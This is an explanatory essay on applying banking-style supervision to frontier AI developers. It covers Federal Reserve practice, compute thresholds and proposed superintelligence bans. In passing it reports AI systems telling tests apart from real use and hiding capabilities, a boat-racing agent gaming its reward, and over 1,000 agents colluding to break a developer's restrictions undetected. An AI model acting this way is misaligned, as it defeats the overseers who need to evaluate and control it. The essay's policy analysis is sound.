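# Supervision as a way to regulate frontier AI developers

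## Why frontier AI is hard to regulate

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a handful of these companies, but many products run on their systems, and governments have begun to write rules for the developers. One proposal is supervision, a form of regulation used in banking, in which officials have standing access to a company's non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. Whether supervision suits frontier AI developers depends on what makes them hard to regulate.

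The list of frontier developers changes as the technology advances. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists six companies that have voluntarily promised the US government to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia. These include most of the leading American developers, though Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) also counts Microsoft as a major developer. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) placed seven models at the frontier in May, including one from the French company Mistral and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

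The debate over how to regulate frontier AI developers goes back largely to a white paper of July 2023, written by two dozen authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" was deliberate, because nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will have such capabilities, and a definition that required proof would apply too late to govern training. As a result, the definition also covers models that turn out to be harmless. Some of the authors would have preferred to leave out danger and define the frontier by the attempt to build new and broad capabilities.

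### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages a model goes through before the public sees it. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then combine it with other software, such as content filters and web search, to make a usable system. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put the figure at tens of millions.

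Frontier companies first use their most advanced models in-house, testing and adjusting them for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). This use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers also increasingly rely on these models to do AI engineering and research. If the company releases the model, it may offer access through an app or a programming interface, which it can later restrict, or it may publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

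*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that waiting until release to regulate is late, because what a company does with its internal models determines which products will exist and how soon. A thief can also steal a model that its developer never meant to release.

### The harms at issue

Regulators worry about misuse, above all that someone will use a model to attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon.

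Loss of control is the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

Disruption across society covers harms caused by the wide use of AI rather than by any single bad act. Examples include large job losses and a decline in people's own judgement. Another is a single fault spreading through hospitals, banks and schools that all depend on the same few models.

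### What regulators do not know

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders mostly do not. Some of this secrecy is justified, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but it leaves officials to make decisions without the evidence. Rebuilding a model to check it is too expensive for an independent laboratory. Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any that outside researchers can study.

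Regulators know even less about AI systems that developers deploy only internally. A regulator can try out a public product, but it has no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls the problem circular: "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." Regulators are also short of people who could interpret the information, because companies have more of the technical expertise and pay far better. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, treats that imbalance as a danger for his own proposal, since officials who depend on a company's experts may come to defer to them.

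Developers themselves do not have a complete account of the risks. Particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and users keep finding new ones after release, which Anderljung and colleagues call the "unexpected capabilities problem." Early users found, for example, that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Tests have also become harder to trust, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can stay hidden during an evaluation. An official who had read all of a developer's files would know far more than officials do today, but would still be unsure how dangerous the model was.

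### Rules that age

The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so laws can fall behind the technology. For example, laws in the European Union, California and New York all define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the two states set it ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

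These thresholds can come to cover too many models. Sexton cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025, and that 239 will have passed the higher American threshold by 2030. A threshold chosen to single out a few exceptional models would then apply to hundreds, many of them far behind the frontier by then.

These thresholds can also come to cover too little. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that if progress stopped depending on ever larger pre-training runs, laws based on the size of those runs would lose their effect just as new methods raised the risk. That shift is at least partly under way. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, although larger training runs still help. EU law lets officials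 respond by adjusting the threshold or by designating a model below it because of what it can do. The laws in California and New York don't explicitly give officials the power to designate models this way.

Bills now under discussion in Washington face the same difficulty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks a draft called the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three serious proposals. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous activity almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Nobody has yet tested the models that would be in use by then, and some have not yet been designed.

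### Uncertainty about the gravest risks

The evidence on AI harms is weakest for the most serious ones. Researchers have documented plenty of AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate imagery, but for catastrophes they rely on laboratory experiments, modelling and theoretical argument. Wills accepts that many risks from AI, especially the most serious, are still speculative, which describes the state of the evidence and does not mean that the risks are small.

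Loss of control shows how unsettled the matter is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant ways. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes sharply higher fears by November, after a report that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's own AI development. People feared that AI would become able to train a more powerful successor by itself, which would speed up progress further and might put it beyond human control. Some expected this as early as the summer of 2027, but estimates differed widely. Lawmakers cannot wait for the experts to agree, and they have no agreed probability to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

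Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that turn out to be useless or harmful. If they wait for firm evidence, AI may cause harm before they have it.

### Two errors and the trade between them

A regulator in this position can err by letting dangerous activity through or by stopping harmless activity. A dangerous release may be impossible to undo, particularly once other people have copies of the model. Needless restriction delays medical, scientific and commercial benefits, and can also make AI less safe. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, worried that badly designed rules would burden research into making AI reliable and so worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve.

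A regulator with poor information can usually stop more dangerous releases only by blocking more harmless ones too. Suppose that developers plan 100 releases, of which 10 would be dangerous, and that the regulator has only a rough test that gives each release a risk score. If the regulator blocks every release above a fairly low score, it might stop 9 of the 10 dangerous releases, but also 40 of the 90 harmless ones. If it raises the threshold, it might block only 10 harmless releases, but let 5 dangerous ones go ahead instead of 1. A test that better separates dangerous releases from harmless ones might stop 9 dangerous releases while blocking only 10 harmless ones.

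Each of the difficulties above makes the test less reliable. Companies keep secret the facts that would help officials tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and the technology changes so fast that last year's warning signs become unreliable. Because the gravest risks are uncertain, officials are not even sure what to test for. This is why Anderljung and colleagues expected any legal definition of frontier AI to cover too much, and urged broad exemptions, clear in advance, for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous.

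Better information does not remove the conflict entirely, because the same ability often serves good and bad ends. Anderljung and colleagues imagine an assistant that can help design new vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which changes to a pathogen would let it escape vaccine immunity. A regulator that understood this model perfectly might still have to give up some benefit to prevent some harm. But it could look for narrower measures, such as checks on who may use the model, instead of choosing between unrestricted release and no release.

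Information is useful to regulators even before they have decided what to do. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments can improve security now, without significantly hindering innovation, through reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protections. The argument is persuasive for these light measures. Deeper access takes more staff time and increases the risk that hackers will target the government's copy of a company's secrets. Information also protects people only if someone has the authority to act on it.

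The main approaches to regulation differ in how and when they use information. A ban forbids an activity outright, while licensing forbids it until an authority permits it. An outcome-based rule sets a result that a company must achieve or avoid and lets the company choose how. Under supervision, officials stay in contact with the company and have the authority to see what it keeps private and decide case by case how to respond. Wills made the fullest case for supervision in a 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which argues that governments should supervise an industry only where no other form of regulation can work, and that frontier AI is such an industry.

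## What regulatory supervision is

The two elements of supervision, access to information and discretion, are both legal powers. Information powers let officials demand documents, question staff, attend meetings and test systems without first opening an investigation. Discretion lets them choose, within legal limits, what to examine and how to respond. According to Wills, a bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, evaluate a new product before it goes on sale, and require the bank to change a practice that looks worrying.

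Access to information and discretion are each of little use without the other. Officials who may demand any document need discretion to choose which ones to request, because no agency has the staff to read everything, and a law that made the choice in advance would amount to a reporting requirement. They also need discretion in how to respond. If they could act only on breaches of written rules, they could do nothing about a danger that no rule mentions, even if it were plain from the files. Discretion without information is worse, since officials would be ordering changes at a company they knew little about.

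American bank supervisors had early trouble both getting accurate information and penalizing banks. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019), a study of the US officials who watch over businesses, describes how a new federal office, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, began to oversee national banks in 1864. At first the office relied on quarterly reports and monthly statements from the banks, and bankers learned to make these look better than the truth. Congress then required at least two surprise examinations a year, in which an examiner could enter any room and open any drawer. But the office's main sanction was to revoke a bank's charter, and it had few milder formal sanctions. It rarely revoked charters, because its job was to prevent bank closures.

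Bankers often use "regulation" more narrowly, to mean writing the rules, and "supervision" to mean overseeing particular banks. Supervisors check that banks obey the rules, but that is only part of their job. US law also lets the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, act against "unsafe or unsound practices", and supervisors largely judge which practices those are.

### A year at a large bank

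*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised the biggest financial companies in the mid-2010s. Six New York Fed employees wrote the paper, with access to the bank's internal staffing records. It aims to explain what supervisors do and leaves open whether that work succeeds.

In February 2016 the Federal Reserve put 16 companies in its group of the largest and most complex, and the New York Fed supervised 12 of them, including JP Morgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Each company had its own supervisory team. Based on hours worked in 2014, the teams had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time members, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as borrowers failing to repay or the bank running short of cash, added about 9 more per company, bringing the typical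 total to roughly 20. A senior officer led the team and dealt with the chief executive and the board. Other members had their own counterparts at the company. Financial analysts, for example, met regularly with the chief financial officer.

At the start of the year, the team worked out which risks mattered most at its bank, given the bank's strategy and finances, and the senior officer planned what to examine and when. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve set the final priorities and discussed them again twice a year. The bank did not get to see the plan. Teams usually had more to look into than they had time for, so they also had to decide what not to examine.

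Most of the work after that was reading and talking. Regular monitoring and other routine duties took up about 60 percent of staff time in 2014. Teams could ask for any report or data the bank produced, and they received many internal reports automatically, some daily. Reports written for the board were especially useful because they showed what information the bank's leaders had when they made a decision. No team could study all of this closely, so members mostly looked for what had changed.

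Supervisors used meetings to learn what the reports left out. Some meetings had a set agenda, while in others managers could raise whatever they thought important. A supervisor might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Supervisors often asked several people at the bank the same question, since conflicting answers can be a sign of trouble.

When an issue needed closer study, the team could open an examination, which is a structured review of a company or of one aspect of its work. A targeted examination of, say, how a bank controls its lending to property developers went through these steps:

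1. The team wrote to the bank to announce the examination and request information.
2. It set down in a memo why it was examining this area, which questions it had to answer and which procedures it would follow.
3. It gathered evidence and compared the bank's practice with the bank's own guidelines, with official or industry standards, or with what similar banks did. Sometimes it checked individual transactions.
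4. It wrote up its findings, presented them to the bank at a closing meeting and then sent a formal report.

More senior staff reviewed the work at each stage. All this took time, so teams often preferred enhanced continuous monitoring, a less formal version of the same work that they could start sooner and adjust as they went.

A horizontal examination covers one issue across several companies at once, so that supervisors can compare them. The Federal Reserve also ran large annual programmes on the same principle. One covered 33 companies in 2016 and assessed whether each had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Federal Reserve could restrict a company's dividends and share buybacks if it objected to the company's capital plan.

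Once a year the team summarised its work in a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. The rating combined marks for risk management, financial condition and the danger that other parts of the group posed to the bank at its centre. Supervisors weighed these marks against each other rather than averaging them. The committee that set the priorities also approved the ratings, usually for all the largest companies at the same time, to keep the standard consistent. Banks kept their ratings private, but a low one could stop a bank from merging or opening branches.

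### The enforcement ladder

Examinations and monitoring often turn up problems, and supervisors can respond with anything from informal advice to stopping an activity. This range of responses is called the enforcement ladder. At the bottom, a New York Fed team could pass on an observation. The table shows the steps above that and how many times supervisors used each one on the largest companies in the New York district between January 2011 and November 2014. The counts come from Eisenbach and colleagues and are rounded to the nearest ten.

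| Step | What it means for the bank | Public? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Must fix an important problem within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Must start at once on a problem that is urgent, or that it has neglected | No | 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding, or "4(m)" agreement | Agrees to fix more serious failings, often under restrictions in the meantime | No | 20 |
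| Formal action, such as a cease and desist order | Must comply with a legally binding order, or pay a fine | Usually | 20 |

Nearly all of these actions were private findings on the two lowest steps. A bank that received one normally drew up a plan to fix the problem. The team reviewed the plan, checked the work and closed the matter once it was satisfied that the change would last. This was often slow. Matters requiring attention that supervisors had closed by November 2014 had been open for 1.4 years on average, and about half of all those issued since 2011 were still open.

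Supervisors could skip the milder steps and issue a formal order if a problem was serious enough. A bank had reason to act on a private finding because it could expect a harsher measure if it didn't. If it broke a formal order, it could face fines, limits on its growth or a demand that it sell part of its business.

Other industries show a similar pattern. By Van Loo's count, Food and Drug Administration inspectors sent 14,590 warning letters in the 2016 fiscal year, while the agency's lawyers took 21 enforcement actions. In the same year, energy companies carried out 98 percent of federal energy auditors' recommendations within six months. Companies may comply because they fear what would happen if they refused, or because officials recommend only what companies are willing to do.

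The enforcement ladder also has an unofficial step, which is to examine a company more often or more closely. This takes up the company's time and money even if the supervisor finds nothing. Van Loo compares it to policing, where the process itself can be a punishment. The threat of closer examination gives companies a reason to be open with supervisors, but the extra examination is also a penalty that no court has reviewed.

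The Federal Reserve has reorganised since the mid-2010s. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, had completed an overhaul of the oversight unit by June. Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026) describes a further restructuring into five regions in October and a plan to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Changes like these are another form of discretion, because the head of an agency can often make supervision stricter or lighter without a new law.

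### Continuous monitoring and dedicated staff

The two elements do not specify how often supervisors look or how well they know each company. Michael Bennett, who has written in support of Wills's proposal, adds two dimensions to cover this. He calls supervision "continuous" when supervisors receive information throughout the year, and "dedicated" when particular staff concentrate on a single company.

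Both are matters of degree. Supervision is least continuous when an agency hears from a company only when the company wants to launch a product. It is more continuous when the agency gets yearly or monthly reports, and more so when it holds regular meetings, makes unscheduled inquiries and receives some data automatically. Even the most continuous supervision does not give everything the same attention. Bank supervisors keep a light watch on the whole company and occasionally study one part in depth, as the New York teams did with their examinations.

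The case for continuous monitoring depends on how quickly problems can develop. If the danger comes mainly from new products, a thorough check before launch and occasional checks afterwards may be enough. But a bank can get into trouble at any time, and an examiner who visits once a year could miss the problem entirely.

Dedicated staff learn things about a company that do not appear in a standard report, such as how its systems fit together and whose opinion counts. They also deal with the same managers repeatedly, so both sides have something to lose by acting in bad faith. However, the arrangement requires many staff and can bring supervisors too close to the company. To limit this closeness, the Federal Reserve allowed team members to spend at most five years with one company, with extensions only in special circumstances. Senior supervisory officers at the largest companies moved on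 sooner, after an average of 2.3 years.

Neither dimension requires supervisors to work inside the company, though people often picture them there. In the decade before 2014, the New York Fed's teams spent about 90 percent of their hours in offices at the banks. In 2014 the figure was about 55 percent, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building for good. By then staff could access the banks' internal systems remotely, and managers wanted them to share more with each other and stay independent of the banks. The teams still concentrated on the same companies. Bennett notes that the Comptroller's office tends to station examiners inside large American banks, while British regulators mostly do not. The case for placing supervisors on site depends on whether there is something they can only see in person.

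### Audits, inspections, investigations and disclosure

Several more familiar practices resemble supervision, and supervisors use some of them. Each lacks part of what defines it.

An audit compares a company's records or practices with a standard and ends in a report. An outside auditor normally works under a contract that sets what the audit covers, and cannot order the company to change anything. Supervisors can widen an investigation as they learn more about a problem, and then insist that the company fix it. They also use auditors' work. The New York teams, for example, drew on a bank's internal auditors when deciding whether the bank had fixed a problem.

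A scheduled inspection gives officials brief access, usually to check a list of known requirements. A company can tidy up beforehand, as bankers once did with their quarterly reports. Surprise visits deal with that problem, but they are still not supervision. In 2016, the Food and Drug Administration made 164,696 unannounced inspections of tobacco sellers, from national chains to family shops, to check for offences such as selling to minors. Inspectors did not need to understand how each business was run or stay in touch with it afterwards.

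Supervisors can inspect a company without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. US courts allow this within limits. For example, Environmental Protection Agency inspectors can enter a factory as part of a neutral plan that covers many sites. Police, by contrast, generally need a warrant or good reason to suspect a crime before they can enter private premises, and they are looking for evidence to support a charge. In 2009 the Supreme Court described the right to oversee a company's affairs as "quite separate from the power to enforce the law."

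The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress set up after the 2008 financial crisis, at first sent enforcement lawyers along on its routine bank examinations. Bankers objected fiercely, and the bureau eventually stopped. According to a former official, it had learned that examination and enforcement were very different jobs. The two are not completely separate, though. Bank examiners have a legal duty to look for embezzlement, and what they find can lead to a prosecution.

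A disclosure law requires companies to publish certain facts or file them with the government. Everyone gets the same information, in a form that the law or the company has chosen, and nobody has to act on it. Supervisors, by contrast, can ask follow-up questions and see drafts that the company decided not to publish. They also keep much of what they learn confidential, which makes companies more willing to talk but gives outsiders little way of judging how well the supervisors are doing. In banking, even the examination reports are private, whereas the US agencies for workplace safety and offshore drilling publish the violations they find and name the companies.

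### Hard cases

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are a clear example of supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives them offices at the plants and keeps them there all year, so its supervision is continuous and dedicated. They work on site because many of the hazards are in the physical equipment and how plant staff run it. The agency relies heavily on staff who monitor plants. Van Loo counted 1,641 of them in about 2016, compared with 115 lawyers.

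The commission's staff also have a choice of responses. They approve construction and changes to equipment in advance, and can investigate violations and recommend charges. In 2015 the agency recorded 715 violations without formally citing the operator, and issued formal citations for 61. Nuclear operators must follow far more detailed technical rules than banks do, so more of the work is checking compliance, but staff still have to decide how serious each lapse is and how to respond.

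Slaughterhouses are harder to classify. Federal meat inspection began after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) exposed filthy conditions in the industry, and the agency responsible had about 8,100 monitoring staff when Van Loo counted. The inspectors, many of them veterinarians, must pass every chicken carcass before a company can sell it, which gives them more direct control over daily production than a bank examiner has. But they use that control mainly to decide whether each carcass is fit to eat, which is closer to licensing. It becomes supervision when inspectors also examine how the plant is run, for example by asking why the same fault keeps recurring. So an official can be present all the time and hold great power over a company without doing much supervision.

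Automated surveillance of securities trades has the opposite mix. Brokers send in records of their trades, and software searches them for signs of manipulation. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that the industry funds and a federal agency oversees. The software monitors trading more continuously than any human examiner could. But it can only search data in a standard format, for patterns that someone has specified or that it has learned from earlier cases. It can't question a trader about a decision or build up an understanding of a particular firm. Such surveillance provides information for supervision, which starts when someone with authority looks at an alert, asks the firm for more information and decides what should happen.

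### How common supervision is

Wills calls supervision well established in industries where companies know more than the government, and lists aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as examples. Bennett finds dedicated, continuous supervision only in finance and nuclear power. These claims are compatible because Bennett's category is narrower. An agency can have the wide access to companies and broad discretion that Wills requires, but have so many sites to cover that its staff visit each one only occasionally.

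Van Loo's survey supports Wills's claim that the two elements are widespread. Van Loo looked at the 19 largest federal agencies that regulate business for "regulatory monitors", officials whose main power is to regularly obtain non-public information from companies outside any legal investigation. Sixteen of the agencies employed them in significant numbers, and in 11, monitors made up more than 85 percent of monitors and lawyers combined. The other three, the Federal Trade Commission and two agencies that deal with employment, relied almost entirely on lawyers.

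Staff numbers show only that agencies collect information. There is also evidence that monitors had discretion. They were responsible for most of the warnings and recommendations at 15 of the 19 agencies, and at 11 or more they could block or suspend a company's business. Van Loo inferred some of this from job titles and interviews, so the figures are rough. His definition is also looser than Wills's, since it would include a tobacco inspector with a narrow checklist. Probably fewer than 16 agencies therefore supervise in the full sense, though the number is well above the two industries on Bennett's list.

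Bennett's "only" is more open to question. Meat inspectors work in slaughterhouses every day, and Van Loo found that agencies with many monitors were generally more likely to keep a continuous presence at the companies they oversee. The claim is more defensible if "dedicated" means that officials study one company as a whole, including its management and plans, rather than just being on site every day. Such teams are expensive, and Bennett argues that they make sense only where a failure would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. He counts just eight American banking groups under the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision.

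## Bans and detailed rules

A ban forbids an activity outright, and no official can permit it. A detailed rule spells out what a company must or must not do, in terms that leave little to interpret. With either, lawmakers decide before any case comes up, whereas a supervisor decides case by case.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive safely". The purpose of the limit is safe driving, but the number is much easier to follow and enforce. Drivers know whether they are obeying it, the police need only a radar gun, and the limit is the same for everyone. Fixed rules for AI would have similar advantages. A developer could plan a training run without guessing how an official would react, and an agency with few technical experts could still spot a violation. Officials would also have less room to favour particular companies.

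### Stand-ins for danger

Lawmakers can't write a rule against danger itself, so they have to name something measurable that usually goes with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses an idea from AI research to explain how this goes wrong. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, which they assumed would lead it to finish the course quickly. Instead, the agent drove in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses over and over while crashing into other boats. The article calls a legal rule "misspecified" when the measure it relies on, like the points in the game, fails to serve the rule's purpose.

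Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is normal. People can drive safely at 60 miles per hour and dangerously at 50, but a simple limit is often worth these errors. The article's historical cases show the effects of a large mismatch.

A rule can cover too much. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the law covers people who share a streaming password or check social media at work when company policy forbids it. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy before courts narrowed the law. One appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement." When nearly everyone breaks a rule, prosecutors choose whom to punish, so the rule no longer guarantees equal treatment.

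A rule can also cover too little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979.

Other rules go out of date. In 1992, Congress wrote detailed requirements for digital music recorders, expecting digital tape to become the standard. The law's definition of a digital music recording left out those stored on computer hard drives. Digital tape never caught on, and a court later held that an early MP3 player was outside the law because it copied its music from a computer.

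Training compute, which the EU, California and New York use to define frontier models, could fail in each of these ways. It is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But this relationship changes over time. Suppose dangerous abilities currently take 8 × 10²⁵ operations, lawmakers cautiously set the threshold at 10²⁵, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, a dangerous model would need only 10²⁵ operations, and after four it would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the number of harmless models above the threshold would keep growing. Moving the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

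The errors matter much more if crossing the threshold is a crime than if the threshold only decides which companies a supervisor looks at.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that there is also a bill in Britain to ban superintelligence.

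The American bill would permanently ban superintelligent systems, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system would qualify if it outperformed people at most mental tasks, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

The Casar-Sanders bill would also ban AI systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)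 adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing their bill, describes an immediate halt to work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Work could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty." The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, so even this ban would rely on officials who can see what happens inside the companies.

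The sponsors argue that developers are losing control of their technology and cannot be trusted to stop. They cite an incident, described in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to pause or halt work if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuse all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Some people in the industry support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who supports it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right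 or extremely wrong".

The definitions have drawn the sharpest criticism. The sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. The ban on precursor traits could reach many ordinary products, although Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. For example, a model that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, on a literal reading of the bill. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so an executive who misjudged an unclear definition might risk prison.

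A different problem with the definition based on destroying humanity is that nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. A lawyer's post, *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*, criticises bans that refer to a future technology capable of causing extinction without a workable definition of its precursors. The lawyer considers a hard limit on computing hardware workable, though imperfect and possible to bypass. The bill's list of precursors is an attempt to supply the missing definition. Listing precursors is sensible because a ban has to apply before the disaster, but several of the listed traits describe useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

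### Banning AI that improves AI

Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called for a ban the day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar hopes some Republicans will support the narrower bill in the new Congress. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

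Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to rewrite part of a training pipeline, and the next model finishes training in 20 percent less time. AI has helped improve AI, because the company will have its next model sooner. A ban on using AI to improve AI that covers this case would also cover much of the everyday engineering at frontier developers. If the ban covers only AI that builds a successor with no human involved, the company can avoid it by having someone approve each step, even if that person approves nearly everything.

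The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies to what a system is able to do. A 20 percent saving may not count as "greatly" accelerating research. But if the same agent could also run whole experiments by itself, the company could not lawfully possess it, even if it used the agent only to answer customers' questions.

A California bill takes another approach and limits what companies do with their models. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They describe two limits that would begin in April 2027 for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development:

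- The developer could use only a certain share of its computing power for frontier research and development, which includes running AI agents.
- For a certain period after a frontier model last changed, the developer could not use it to automate this research or to "materially improve" how it trains models.

The bill does not yet specify the share or the period, but how it applies to the coding agent is fairly clear. If the agent runs on a new frontier model and a 20 percent saving counts as "material", the engineer has to wait. After that, the work is legal, but the computing power it uses counts towards the cap.

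The clearer wording also makes the gaps easier to find. Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained small model could already outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. A developer could also let a start-up do the research and then benefit from the results, or choose a way of counting operations that makes its research share look small.

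Enforcement would also be difficult. Outsiders can't see how a developer divides up its computing power, whereas anyone with a radar gun can check a car's speed on a public road. SB 27 would not require independent verification of developers' reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit them before then. Enforcing a precise rule about a company's internal work requires some of the access that supervisors have.

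### When a ban is better than supervision

The best argument for a ban is that some mistakes are too serious to risk even once. If a supervisor approves 50 dangerous projects case by case, and each carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. A society might accept that risk of an expensive accident, but not of human extinction.

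*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. It also considers how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10 percent. It proposes an agreement to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers have adequate safeguards.

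Supervisors' discretion is also of little use when nobody can tell a safe project from a dangerous one. If no available test could show that a superintelligent system was safe, more access to a company's files would not help supervisors decide whether to allow it. A company that had already invested billions would still press them to approve it, and a ban takes that decision away from them.

A ban prevents whatever good the activity would have done, and a ban in one country may simply move the work elsewhere. The American bill would therefore direct the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders has compared the task to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. But nuclear weapons require rare materials that are hard to make in secret, which helps those agreements work. Governments can track large numbers of AI chips in a similar way, though a better training method can spread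 as easily as any other text.

A ban is therefore better than supervision when a single mistake would be irreversible and lawmakers can define the activity without catching much that is harmless. The case for a ban is stronger if outsiders can see when someone breaks it. Publishing the parameters of a model that has failed a specified weapons test would be a good activity to ban, because the act is public and nobody can undo it. The ability to speed up AI research is poorly suited to a ban, since the same skills produce ordinary software. Superintelligence could cause irreversible harm, but the dispute over the bill's definitions shows how hard it is to ban without also banning useful systems.

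### Loopholes

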